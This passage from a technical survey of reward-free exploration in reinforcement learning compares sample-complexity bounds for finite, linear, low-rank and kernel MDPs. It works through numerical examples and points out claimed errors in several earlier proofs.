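Wang avoids this factor with a technique called chaining, which approximates a mixture in a series of steps with errors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The optimal value for the mixture is the sum of the changes in value from each approximation to the next. The error in estimating each change is proportional to the size of the change times the square root of the logarithm of the number of possible approximations. As the approximation error falls from 1/2 to 1/64, that logarithm grows by a factor of 1,024, but the changes in value become 32 times smaller. Since √1,024 = 32, the two effects cancel and each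 step contributes about the same estimation error.

With H = 10 and ε = 0.2, the chain has ten links, so the total error is about ten times that of one link. The number of links grows only as log(H/ε). A further argument, about how variances add up along an episode, shows that the rate stays at H³.

Once log(em) exceeds S, covering all possible value functions, which have only S numbers each, and planning for the requested mixture directly takes fewer samples. The learner can tell in advance which method needs fewer. Both methods query every state and action equally often and use the component rewards only for planning, so the components could stay hidden during sampling as long as they do not depend on the data.

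### The error in the earlier lower bound

Wang's upper bound is hard to reconcile with the factor of min(m, S) in Wu and colleagues' lower bound. Wang reports that a lemma in the earlier proof fails, and checking the lemma confirms that it does.

The lemma uses the one-state environment of Jin and colleagues, in which each action leads to one of m final states, each with probability close to 1/m. The i-th component gives a reward of 1 in the i-th final state and 0 elsewhere, so a mixture's reward in each final state equals the weight on the matching component. Wu and colleagues argue that mixtures can reproduce any reward on the final states, so the original lower bound carries over. But a mixture's weights sum to 1, so it cannot reproduce the rewards in the original proof, which sum to about m/2.

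In the earlier example with 100 final states and a tilt of 0.24, an action leads to each final state with a probability of 0.0076 or 0.0124. Even if a mixture puts all its weight on one final state, the agent earns between 0.0076 and 0.0124 on average, whatever it does. The lemma requires policies that are accurate to within 0.24/12 = 0.02. Every policy is that accurate, even a random one, so the agent needs no data. The same is true whenever m is at least 24, because the expected rewards of different actions then differ by at most a twelfth of the tilt.

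Wu and colleagues also study an agent that receives new weights before every episode and must keep its regret low. Their lower bound on this regret depends on the same lemma, so it has no valid proof either.

The lemma's comparison would hold if each weight could take any value between 0 and 1 and the weights did not have to sum to 1. With m components that each reward a different state, setting every weight to 0 or 1 would then produce 2^m rewards, one for each subset of those states. The logarithm of 2^m is proportional to m, so a factor linear in m is plausible in this case.

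### Mixtures without a simulator

Nobody has yet shown that the factor of log m for mixtures holds for an agent that explores in episodes. In Wang's comparison of known results, the best upper bound for this case still has the factor of min(m, S) from Wu and colleagues. Wang's proof requires the same number of samples from every state and action, which an agent that has to travel to each state cannot arrange.

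The results for lists narrow the range when transitions may change from step to step. An agent prepared for all mixtures is also prepared for the m separate rewards, so Chen and Zhang's lower bound applies to it. For an upper bound, their algorithm can treat a fine grid of mixtures as an ordinary list. The logarithm of the grid's size is about m, up to a factor of log(H/ε), and RF-Express limits the total factor to S. The table gives the factors for the running example, omitting constants and other logarithms.

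| Rewards in the mixture | Enough with a simulator | Necessary in episodes | Enough in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

The upper and lower bounds on the number of episodes differ by a factor of about 4 for ten objectives and about 145 for 1,000. With 1,000 objectives, the best proven method needs no fewer episodes than preparing for every reward.

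## Does the extra cost remain when the environment has linear structure?

In a linear MDP, d known features describe every state and action. In the worst case, preparing for every reward and learning for one known reward both take a number of episodes proportional to d², so the overhead disappears apart from powers of H. But "every reward" means a much smaller set of rewards in a linear MDP than in a finite one, and finite MDPs still have an overhead of a factor of S.

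### Features instead of states

Bounds that contain S are of little use in large environments. A machine with 50 on/off sensors has 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. With 10 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, even the single-reward rate of SAH³/ε² gives more than 10²⁰ episodes. The agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to apply what it learns in one state to others.

Features make this possible. A feature map φ turns each state and action into a list of d numbers, which designers choose by hand or take from a neural network they have already trained. An MDP is linear if

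Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μₕ(s′)⟩ and rₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩,

where ⟨x, y⟩ stands for x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d. The agent knows φ but not μ, and it learns θ only when it receives the reward. The vector φ(s, a) has length at most 1, and θₕ has length at most √d.

Suppose a news site recommends one article at each step. The state is the reader's current interest, which can take a million values. Each article has two features, its shares of sport and politics, so d = 2. If the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, the reader's next interest comes from an unknown sport distribution with probability 0.7 and an unknown politics distribution with probability 0.3. If a value function V averages 5 under the sport distribution and 2 under the politics distribution, the expected future reward after this article is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. For an article with shares of 0.2 and 0.8, it is 2.6. The agent has to estimate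 only two averages at each step, however many articles and interests there are.

In every linear MDP, the average of V over the next states is also ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩ for some list w of d numbers, which the agent can estimate by linear regression.

The linear MDP assumption is strong, because every next-state distribution has to be a combination of the same d building blocks. In a grid of a million cells where each move leads to a neighbouring cell with certainty, each next-state distribution puts all its probability on one cell. None of these distributions is a combination of the others, so d has to be at least a million. A linear MDP with few features therefore cannot describe ordinary navigation.

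### Exploring where the features are unfamiliar

In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), Wang, Du and colleagues gave a reward-free algorithm for linear MDPs whose sample complexity does not depend on S or A. They also proved that reward-free exploration can take exponentially many episodes when only the optimal values are linear.

For each step h, their algorithm keeps a d × d matrix Λₕ, the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all recorded visits. Its uncertainty about a state and action is

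√(φᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ).

Suppose the news site has recommended 99 articles entirely about sport. Its uncertainty is then 0.1 for another sport article and 1 for an article entirely about politics. For an article that is 70 per cent sport and 30 per cent politics, the uncertainty is about 0.31, even if no reader has seen that article. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to 1/√(1 + n) after n visits to the pair.

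Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and does the following at each one:

1. It computes a bonus u, equal to β times the uncertainty and capped at H, where β is about dH.
2. It sets the exploration reward to u/H, which keeps it between 0 and 1.
3. It fits weights w by least squares, so that ⟨φ, w⟩ predicts the next step's value function at the recorded next states.
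4. It sets Q to the smaller of H and ⟨φ, w⟩ + u/H + u, and V to the highest Q among the actions.

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q in every state it reaches. After exploration, it plans the same way using all the data, with the real reward in place of u/H.

During exploration, the agent is an ordinary optimistic learner whose reward is its own uncertainty. Such a learner eventually collects almost as much reward as the best policy could. But there is only a limited amount of uncertainty to collect. At any one step, the squared uncertainties over K episodes add up to at most 2d log(1 + K/d), which is about 230 for ten features and a million episodes. Wang and colleagues conclude that after K episodes, no policy can expect to collect more than about √(d³H⁴/K) in exploration reward. Undoing the division by H turns this into a total bonus of √(d³H⁶/K), which also limits the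 loss of any policy the agent returns. It falls to ε after

d³H⁶/ε²

episodes, up to constants and logarithms.

### Collecting data in every feature direction

Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduced the main term to d²H⁵/ε² in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*. As in Jin and colleagues' earlier method for finite MDPs, the agent uses artificial rewards to learn how to reach every part of the environment, but the parts are now directions in feature space instead of single states.

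The method explores for each of the H steps separately, in rounds. Each round has a target set of feature vectors, which at first contains every vector of length at most 1. The agent earns an artificial reward of 1 for reaching a target whose uncertainty is above a chosen tolerance. Below the tolerance, the reward shrinks in proportion to the squared uncertainty, and outside the target set it is zero. The agent pursues this changing reward with a single-reward algorithm called FORCE. At the end of the round, the method removes from the target set every vector whose uncertainty is within the tolerance. With high probability, no policy reaches the vectors that remain after round i more often than once in 2ⁱ episodes.

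The tolerance doubles each round, because errors matter less in places the agent can rarely reach. Doubling it cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter, but each sample takes twice as many episodes to collect, so each round needs about half as many episodes as the one before. All the rounds together therefore need at most about twice as many episodes as the first. The total is of order d²H⁴/ε² episodes, and repeating the procedure for all H steps raises it to d²H⁵/ε².

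Treating the steps separately also removes a factor of d from the number of episodes. When the agent plans for step h, it averages a value function that contains the bonus for step h + 1. This bonus depends on the matrix Λₕ₊₁, which has d² entries. In the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, the same episodes supply the data for both steps, so the error bound has to cover every matrix that could have arisen. Wagenmaker and colleagues use different episodes for the two steps and can treat the matrix as fixed. This reduces β from about dH to about √d × H, and the number of episodes is proportional to β². However, each step gets only a share of the episodes, which adds a factor of H to the total.

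The result depends on FORCE having a smaller error bound when the best achievable reward is small, just as the finite case depends on EULER having this property. Wagenmaker and colleagues calculate that using an ordinary single-reward algorithm instead would raise the total to d⁴H⁸/ε². With FORCE, learning to reach the targets adds only a burn-in term of d^(9/2)H⁶/ε.

This burn-in term is still large. With d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.2, the main term is 250 million episodes and the burn-in term is about 160 billion. Wang and colleagues' bound has no burn-in term and is 25 billion episodes. The newer bound is lower only when ε is below about 0.03, and its main term exceeds its burn-in term only when ε is below about 0.0003.

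### One reward can already require d² episodes

Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that even one known reward takes d²H²/ε² episodes in the worst case, up to a constant. In their hard environment, the agent's first action can be any d-dimensional unit vector x. This action leads to a good state with probability ½ + ⟨θ, x⟩, and otherwise to one of d bad states. The agent then stays in that state and receives a reward of 1 per step if it is the good state and 0 if it is a bad one. Each coordinate of θ is either m or −m, and the agent knows the reward but not these signs.

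The best action points in the direction of θ and succeeds with probability ½ + √d × m. To come close to that probability, the agent has to get most of the signs of θ's coordinates right. An action with coordinates of equal size and half the signs wrong succeeds only half of the time. In a bandit with d separate arms, by contrast, the agent only has to find one good arm.

An episode provides little information about the signs, because it amounts to one toss of a nearly fair coin. It provides at most 20m²xᵢ² of information about the i-th sign. The squares of the coordinates of x add up to 1, so one episode provides at most 20m² of information about all the signs together, and learning d signs takes on the order of d/m² episodes.

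The remaining question is how small m can be while the signs still matter. Reaching the good state earns a reward of about H, so the advantage of the best action is about √d × m × H. This is of order ε if m² = ε²/(dH²). Substituting this into d/m² gives

d²H²/ε².

With fewer episodes than a constant times this, every algorithm has at least a 10 per cent chance of failing in one of these environments. The constant from the proof is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the result shows how the requirement grows but gives no useful minimum for small environments.

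### Why covering every reward adds so little

The error bound in the proof of Wagenmaker and colleagues shows why the two requirements grow at the same rate in d. Suppose first that the agent has to average a single fixed value function. The regression estimates d weights, and the predictions have to be accurate for feature vectors pointing in any direction. This already contributes a term of

(d/2) × log(1 + K)

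to the squared error bound, where K is the number of samples.

The proof covers every linear reward by laying a fine grid over all the value functions the planner might produce. Once the bonus is fixed, d weights determine each of these functions, so the logarithm of the grid's size is proportional to d. Covering every reward therefore adds a second term of order d to a bound that already contains one.

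In a finite MDP, the corresponding bound for a fixed value function has only constant and logarithmic terms, so the order-S term that comes from covering every reward determines the rate.

Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest instead that the factor of S appears in finite MDPs because an agent that knows its reward can concentrate on the transitions that lead to high reward. The later result of Li and colleagues counts against this, because their agent avoids the factor of S at small ε without seeing its reward.

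### The factor of S in finite MDPs remains

Every finite MDP is also a linear MDP with d = SA, because each state-action pair can have its own feature. The result for linear MDPs therefore applies to finite MDPs, but the overhead remains there, as the lower bound of Jin and colleagues shows. The table gives the bounds for the running example, where SA = 10,000.

| Bound | Rate | Episodes in the example |
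|---|---|---|
| One reward, finite MDPs | SAH³/ε² | 250 million |
| Every reward, finite MDPs | S²AH³/ε² | 250 billion |
| One reward, lower bound for linear MDPs | d²H²/ε² | 250 billion |
| Every linear reward, upper bound for linear MDPs | d²H⁵/ε² | 250 trillion |

The upper bound for linear MDPs also holds for finite MDPs, but it is 1,000 times the bound for RF-Express. Even ignoring the powers of H, the d² in the linear bound equals S²A², which is larger than the S²A in the RF-Express bound.

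The lower bound for linear MDPs does not apply to finite MDPs. Some linear MDP with 10,000 features needs as many episodes as the bound states for one reward, but the MDP in the proof has infinitely many actions that share those features. Finite MDPs with separate features are easier, and 250 million episodes are enough for one reward. The overhead disappears in the wider class of linear MDPs because the hardest ones need many more episodes even for one reward.

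Using a small number of features can greatly reduce the exploration needed in an environment with many states, but it also limits the rewards. With d features, a linear reward is determined by only d numbers per step. Suppose the episode in Jin and colleagues' one-state environment, where A actions lead to many final states, ends after the agent receives its reward in a final state. If all the final states share one feature, A + 1 features are enough to describe this environment. But then every linear reward has the same value in all the final states, so the hidden patterns make no difference. For rewards to take arbitrary values in the final states, each of those states needs its own feature, so d grows with S.

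Wagenmaker and colleagues remark that their method needs little modification for nonlinear rewards if the agent can look up the reward of every state and action. This is plausible for one nonlinear reward fixed in advance, but the method cannot prepare an agent for all nonlinear rewards at once at the same rate. In the environment with A + 1 features, preparing for every bounded reward takes a number of episodes proportional to the number of final states, which can grow without changing d.

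### The gap in the horizon

Wagenmaker and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H³, or 1,000 when H = 10, so the bounds do not rule out an overhead that grows with the horizon. The researchers expect that better proofs could lower the upper bound and raise the lower one until they meet. Their main argument is that in finite MDPs, the optimal rates for one reward and for every reward contain the same power of H. For one known reward, they cite an earlier algorithm that takes d²H⁴/ε² episodes but is too slow to compute in practice.

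*Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) closes the corresponding gap for linear mixture MDPs, a related model in which the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of d known functions and only the weights are unknown. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, preparing for every reward takes about d²/ε² episodes, which matches the rate of a lower bound. The number of episodes depends on H only through logarithms.

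This doesn't settle the question for linear MDPs. There, the agent knows the weights φ(s, a) but has to learn about d unknown functions, each defined on the whole set of states, rather than just d unknown weights as in a linear mixture MDP.

### When the features are unknown

A low-rank MDP has the same formula for its transitions as a linear MDP, but the agent doesn't know the features. It has only a set of candidate models that includes the true one. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, proved a lower bound of HdA/ε² for this case, with an episode's total reward capped at 1. Their algorithm, RAFFLE, prepares for every reward in about

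H³d²A(d² + A)/ε²

episodes. It chooses the candidate model that makes the recorded transitions most likely, then explores where the features of that model are unfamiliar. The previous algorithm with the same guarantee needed H²²A⁹d⁷/ε¹⁰ episodes.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that low-rank MDPs are harder than linear MDPs by at least a factor of A, because the upper bound of Wang and colleagues does not contain A. The formulas in Cheng and colleagues' paper support a weaker claim. On that paper's reward scale, the upper bound of Wang and colleagues is d³H⁴/ε². The lower bound for low-rank MDPs exceeds it only if there are more than d²H³ actions, which is 100,000 when d = H = 10. Using the main term of Wagenmaker and colleagues' bound instead lowers this threshold to dH², or 1,000 actions.

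These results do not show whether preparing for every reward takes more exploration than learning for one in low-rank MDPs. RAFFLE's bound for every reward is smaller than the H⁵d⁴A²/ε² bound that Cheng and colleagues cite for one known reward. But when d, H and A are all 10, RAFFLE's bound is 110,000 times the lower bound, so preparing for every reward could still take much more exploration.

The rate for RAFFLE also omits a factor that is logarithmic in the number of candidate models. In the environment of Jin and colleagues, every combination of hidden patterns is a separate candidate, and the logarithm of the number of candidates is proportional to SA. The full rate can therefore still depend on the number of states.

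### Kernels and mixtures of rewards

Kernel models extend the linear approach to infinitely many features. A kernel measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and the agent predicts similar consequences for similar pairs. The number of samples it needs depends on how quickly the importance of successive features declines.

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study reward-free exploration with such models. If the agent has a simulator, their algorithm always queries the state and action with the highest uncertainty. Without a simulator, the agent has to travel to such places, which adds a factor of H. For the widely used Matérn kernels, with smoothness ν and inputs of dimension d, the sample complexity without a simulator is about

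H × (H³/ε)^(2 + d/ν).

With d = ν = 2, the exponent of 1/ε is 3, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 8. In finite and linear MDPs, it multiplies the main term by 4. A lower bound for bandits with a single unknown payoff function has the same dependence on ε, so Kayal and colleagues conclude that their rate is optimal in ε. This suggests that here too, hiding the reward doesn't worsen the dependence on ε. But an agent that receives the full reward has nothing to learn in a one-step bandit, so proving this would require encoding the payoffs in the transitions, as Wagenmaker and colleagues do. Because the bandit bound has H = 1, it also doesn't show how the number of samples must depend on the horizon. In the example with exponent 3, the upper bound grows as H¹⁰.

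Hu and Yu studied weighted mixtures of rewards in *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration* (2026), which also uses linear MDPs. Their method estimates each objective separately and combines the estimates only when a user requests a weighting. They warn that combining past outcomes using weights chosen later can make learning statistically unreliable.

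In a linear MDP, a weighted average of linear rewards is itself a linear reward. The method of Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore prepares an agent for every mixture of any number of linear rewards, and the main term of its bound, d²H⁵/ε², does not depend on that number. In finite MDPs, the best bound for an agent that explores in episodes still grows in proportion to the number of component rewards until that number reaches S.

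## When is preparing for every reward exponentially harder?

Preparing for every reward can take exponentially more exploration than learning for one known reward when the features describe how valuable actions are but not where they lead. In a deterministic environment of this kind with H steps and d features, an agent that sees its reward while exploring has at most dH suboptimal episodes. An agent that sees the reward only afterwards may need on the order of 2^H episodes. The gap disappears if the agent has a simulator. In some other settings, learning for even one known reward takes exponentially many episodes.

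### Features that describe only values

In a linear MDP, the features describe the transitions as well as the rewards. A weaker assumption, called linear Q⋆, requires only that the optimal values are linear in the features:

Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θₕ⟩

for every state, action and step. The agent knows the feature map φ but not the weights θₕ. Every linear MDP satisfies this assumption, but many other environments do too.

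Suppose a robot on a ring of a million cells moves one cell clockwise or anticlockwise at each step and earns 1 for every clockwise move. With k steps left, moving clockwise is worth k and moving anticlockwise is worth k − 1 in every cell. Two features can describe these values, one that is always 1 and one that indicates the direction. A linear MDP would need at least a million features for the ring, as for the earlier grid of a million cells.

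The two features don't encode how to reach a particular cell, so if the reward moved to one cell, the optimal values would no longer be linear in the features. Whether Q⋆ is linear therefore depends on both the environment and the reward. An agent that explores without a reward only has to prepare for rewards that make Q⋆ linear, but it cannot use that linearity until it receives a reward.

### A tree with a hidden gate

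Wang and colleagues prove their exponential lower bound with a deterministic environment shaped like a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and moves left or right at each step until it reaches one of the 2^(H−3) leaves, where it chooses left or right once more. One of the 2^(H−2) combinations of leaf and action leads to a gate, and all the others lead to a dead end. At the gate, only one of two actions leads to the goal. The combination that leads to the gate and the action that leads to the goal are chosen at random, and they are the only parts of the transitions the agent doesn't know.

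Each combination of state and action in the tree has a feature vector of length 1, and any two vectors at the same step are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product between −0.01 and 0.01. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of such vectors that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d. For H = 50, about 2.7 million dimensions are enough for the 281 trillion combinations at the leaves. Each of the two actions at the gate has its own feature.

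After exploration, the agent receives a reward that makes the path through the gate to the goal worth 0.5. At each step in the tree, the weights θₕ are half the feature vector of the correct action on this path. That action therefore has an optimal value of 0.5, and every other action has a value between −0.005 and 0.005. The reward for an action is its optimal value minus the best value available at the next step. On the correct path, these two values are equal, so the agent earns nothing until the goal, where it receives 0.5. Elsewhere in the tree, rewards are at most 0.01 in size. Some are negative, but adding a small constant to every reward would make them all nonnegative.

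The small rewards make the optimal values linear. Without them, one combination at the leaves would be worth 0.5 and all the others exactly 0. No linear function of the features can produce this pattern, because the feature vectors overlap slightly.

### Why exploring without the reward fails

In each episode, the agent tries one combination of leaf and action. Until it finds the gate, every episode ends in the same dead end, and the features and known transitions provide no information about where the gate is. After K episodes, the chance that the agent has found the gate is at most K/2^(H−2).

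When the reward arrives, the agent can work out the path to the gate from the small rewards in the tree. But the reward function is the same whichever action at the gate leads to the goal. An agent that has never been at the gate can only guess, and a wrong guess loses the entire 0.5. If p is its chance of having found the gate, it succeeds with probability at most

p + (1 − p)/2.

To succeed 90 per cent of the time, it needs p to be at least 0.8, which takes at least 0.8 × 2^(H−2) episodes. With H = 50, that is about 225 trillion episodes.

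The tree has about 2^(H−2) states, so this is close to one episode per state. With the features, the agent needs almost as many episodes as it would if it treated every state separately.

This result holds even with a single hidden reward. The agent fails on the only reward it receives, even though that reward was chosen without looking at the data. In finite MDPs, by contrast, hiding one reward does not change the main term.

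### How seeing the reward helps

If the agent sees rewards while it explores, the same tree is much easier. When an action at a leaf leads to the dead end, the agent's reward for that action equals ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩, because the dead end is worth nothing. This gives it one linear equation for the d unknown weights. After at most d episodes with linearly independent features, it can solve for the weights, which identify the winning combination, and then go to the gate and try an action there. With H = 50, this takes about 2.7 million episodes instead of 225 trillion.

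*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) proved that this works in every deterministic environment with deterministic rewards and linear optimal values. Its algorithm, optimistic constraint propagation, keeps track of every value function that is consistent with its experience. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of these functions.

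If an episode is suboptimal, the agent must have taken at least one action whose value its earlier experience did not determine. The agent already knows the values of everything that came after the last such action, so it can now calculate that action's value exactly. With d features, d independent values determine all the others at a given step, so the agent can learn a new value this way at most d times per step, or dH times in total. If every episode starts in the same state, at least one of the first dH + 1 episodes is optimal, and the agent can repeat the best one.

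The two agents face the same environment, features and reward, and differ only in when they learn the reward. Both can eventually work out where the gate is, but the agent that learns the reward after exploring can no longer go there.

### How a simulator helps

Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with a simulator can prepare for every reward in a deterministic environment with only dH queries. At each step, the agent picks d state-action pairs whose features form a basis, so every other pair's feature vector is a weighted sum of theirs. It then queries the simulator for the state each basis pair leads to. Once the reward is known, the agent works backwards from the last step. It computes the value of each basis pair as its reward plus the best value at the next state, then uses the same weighted sums to compute the values of all other pairs.

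In the tree, the two actions at the gate have features that no other state-action pair at that step can replace, so the basis must include both. The agent therefore learns which action leads to the goal without having to find a route to the gate.

This advantage comes from reaching states the agent has never visited. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) distinguishes global access, where the agent can query any state, from local access, where it can query only states it has already encountered. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, an agent without a simulator can return to any earlier state by repeating the actions that led there. Local access therefore adds little, and the exponential lower bound for the tree still applies.

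### When one reward is exponentially hard too

In 2020, Wang and colleagues called it an open problem whether linear optimal values are enough to learn efficiently for one reward in general. Later that year, *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* showed that they are not enough in environments with exponentially many actions, even for agents with a simulator. Weisz and colleagues then showed that the problem is still exponentially hard when the number of actions is only proportional to the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2).

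These results use deterministic transitions, like the theorem of Wen and Van Roy, but their rewards are random. In the tree, the agent solved for the weights using exact rewards, and noise can hide the small differences in reward it relied on. Noise matters less when there are few actions, because Weisz and colleagues also give a method whose number of queries is polynomial in d and H for any fixed number of actions. The method needs only local access, so an agent that explores in episodes can use it in a deterministic environment. The tree has two actions, so the exponential gap between seeing the reward and not seeing it remains even with noisy rewards.

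Noise can also make learning one reward harder than preparing for every reward. An agent that receives the average reward of every state and action after exploring does not have to estimate any rewards. With a simulator and deterministic transitions, it still needs only dH queries to prepare for every reward, while an agent that has to learn one noisy reward from samples may need exponentially many.

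Random transitions make even one reward exponentially hard to learn in another way. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) studies environments where the best action in every state beats the next best by a fixed margin. In its construction, one action is special, and each move has at least an even chance of trapping the agent in a state it cannot leave. The agent can identify the special action only by trying it or by reaching the last step without getting trapped. With 10,000 features there can be about 10¹⁵ actions, and the chance of reaching step 50 without getting trapped is at most about 2 in 10¹⁵. A simulator removes the difficulty because it lets the agent query the last step directly. The difficulty also depends on the agent having to collect rewards to learn them, because the full reward function would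 reveal the special action.

### What the features have to describe

Wang and colleagues conclude that reward-free exploration might require features that encode information about the transitions. Their two results support this, since linear MDPs have such features and need polynomially many episodes, while linear Q⋆ does not guarantee them and can require exponentially many. But the features do not have to describe the transitions completely.

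Linear completeness is an intermediate assumption. For any linear function of the features at the next step, it requires the average of the function's best value over the next states to be linear in the current features. The tree violates this. If a function is 1 at the gate and 0 at the dead end, the average is 1 for one combination at the leaves and 0 for all the others, which is not linear. Under linear Q⋆, the small rewards offset this nonlinearity, but they are absent during exploration.

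Chen, Modi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL*, show that completeness is enough for a broad range of function classes, including nonlinear ones. Their algorithm, RFOLIVE, starts with a class of candidate value functions. It explores as if the reward were zero everywhere, so that every policy is worth nothing and any function that predicts a positive value must be wrong. The algorithm then does the following:

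1. It forms all differences between two candidates and finds the one that predicts the highest value.
2. It follows the policy that this function recommends and finds a step where the function's value does not match its own average prediction for the next step.
3. It collects data at that step, saves them, and discards every function that fails the same check there.
4. It repeats this until the most optimistic remaining function passes the check at every step.

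When the reward arrives, RFOLIVE adds it to each candidate, discards those that fail the check on any saved dataset, and follows the remaining candidate that predicts the highest value. If a candidate greatly overestimates what the agent can earn, subtracting the true optimal values from it cancels the reward and leaves, roughly, a function that predicts a large value where the true value is zero. RFOLIVE must have discarded such a function while exploring, and the data that ruled it out also rule out the candidate.

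The number of episodes depends on the Bellman eluder dimension, which is roughly how many datasets in a row can each expose an error that all the earlier ones missed. If this dimension is D, RFOLIVE needs about

(H⁷d_F + H⁵d_R)D²/ε²

episodes, where d_F and d_R measure the complexity of the function class and the reward class. With linear completeness and known features, this becomes d³H⁸/ε². In a linear MDP with d = H = 10, that is 10,000 times the main term of the bound by Wagenmaker and colleagues, but it is still polynomial. A variant of RFOLIVE handles low-rank MDPs, where the features are unknown, at the expense of a factor of A. Earlier algorithms for both settings assumed that the agent could reach every state or feature direction with reasonable probability, which RFOLIVE does not require. However, no efficient way to compute its steps is known in general.

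### Unknown features

Linear completeness is no longer enough if the agent has only a list of candidate feature maps. Chen and colleagues prove this with another binary tree, in which one of 2^(H−1) combinations of leaf and action leads to a reward of 1 and the rest lead to 0. The correct feature map has a single feature, which is 1 on the path to the reward and 0 elsewhere. The list contains such a feature for every possible path, so the agent can't use it to tell which path is right. With H = 50, the logarithm of the number of candidate maps is only about 850, but there are about 560 trillion combinations to test.

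The agent knows the reward from the start, but even with a simulator it still has to find one combination among 2^(H−1). Unlike the tree of Wang and colleagues, this problem has no small rewards along the way that the agent could use to work out the path. The problem is exponentially hard because the agent doesn't know the features, not because it has to prepare for every reward.

| Assumption | Exploration | One reward, seen while exploring | Every reward, revealed afterwards |
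|---|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP, known features | Episodes | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear completeness, known features | Episodes | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear Q⋆, deterministic | Episodes | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Linear Q⋆, deterministic | Simulator | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Linear Q⋆, random transitions, exponentially many actions | Episodes | Exponential | Exponential |
| Linear completeness, unknown features | Episodes or simulator | Exponential | Exponential |

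### Where the boundary lies

For one reward, the algorithm RFOLIVE builds on works without completeness if the Bellman eluder dimension is low and the class contains the optimal value function. Chen and colleagues conjecture that these two conditions are not enough for reward-free exploration. As evidence, they give a two-step example in which RFOLIVE supposedly fails a quarter of the time, even with unlimited data.

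The example contains an arithmetic error. In one state, a misleading candidate's value and the reward are both 0.1, but the paper gives their sum as 0.1 instead of 0.2. With the correct sum, the data that RFOLIVE collected in that state rule out the candidate and the algorithm returns the right policy, so the example does not support the conjecture. The lower bound of Wang and colleagues is consistent with the conjecture, but their theorem does not require a low Bellman eluder dimension.

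Other work assumes different information about the environment instead of completeness. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (Chen, 2022) defines a measure of difficulty for reward-free learning and proves that it determines whether efficient learning is possible. Its algorithms estimate a model of the environment. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) gives a method that uses a class of functions in place of a class of models containing the true one. The functions must be able to represent certain density ratios, which compare how often different policies visit the same states. These ratios also depend on the transitions, so the method is consistent with the conclusion of Wang and colleagues.

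For a single reward, *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes a stronger assumption than linear Q⋆, namely that the values of every policy are linear in the features, not just the optimal values. For deterministic transitions with random starting states and random rewards, it gives the first algorithm that learns efficiently without a simulator and is also practical to compute. The algorithm's regret over T episodes is about √(d²H⁶T), so reaching an average loss of ε takes about d²H⁶/ε² episodes.

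Wang and colleagues' tree does not satisfy this stronger assumption. If a policy takes the wrong action at the gate, the value of the winning combination at the leaves drops to 0, while the values of all other combinations stay the same. Those other values determine every weight, and the weights give the winning combination a value of 0.5 instead of 0. The exponential lower bound therefore does not apply under Ke and colleagues' assumption. However, their algorithm does not show that reward-free exploration is efficient under that assumption, because it needs to observe rewards.

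## Is the extra cost smaller in environments that are not the worst case?

Many environments require less extra exploration than the worst case. If each action can lead to at most k next states, preparing for every reward takes about k times as many episodes as learning for one, instead of S times, where S is the number of states. Other favourable conditions, such as large differences in value between actions, also make it easier to learn for a single reward, so the overhead may stay the same or grow. Safety limits and infrequent policy updates do not add another factor of S to the known bounds.

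### When each action has few outcomes

The lower bound for reward-free exploration relies on actions that can each lead to a large share of the states, but many environments have no such actions. For example, a robot on a grid of 1,000 cells can end up only in a neighbouring cell or stay where it is, so each move has at most five outcomes.

Suppose an action leads to k next states with equal probability and the agent tries it n times. The number of visits to each next state then has a standard deviation of √(n(k − 1))/k, and the same calculation as for 100 next states gives a total variation error of about

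0.4 × √((k − 1)/n).

The total number of states, S, does not appear. States that the action cannot reach never turn up in the data, so the agent correctly estimates their probability as zero.

For a given number k of possible next states, equal probabilities are the worst case. If an action leads to one state with probability 0.99 and spreads the rest over 99 others, the error in the estimated probabilities after 10,000 tries is about 0.004, compared with 0.04 when all 100 states are equally likely.

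RF-Express has S in its confidence term because a next-state distribution can have up to S entries. If the agent knows that no action has more than k outcomes, it can use k instead, and the bound becomes kSAH³/ε² episodes. This rate follows from the proof for RF-Express, but Ménard and colleagues don't state it as a theorem. Ridel and Cohen's construction gives a lower bound of the same order if all the copies of the start state lead to the same k final states and k is large enough for the hidden patterns to differ.

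Preparing for one known reward is no easier in the worst case when each action has few outcomes, because in the hardest environments for one reward, each uncertain action already has only two. The overhead therefore falls from S to about k. The table shows the error after 10,000 tries of one action, and the episodes needed to prepare for every reward in the running example, where one reward takes 250 million episodes.

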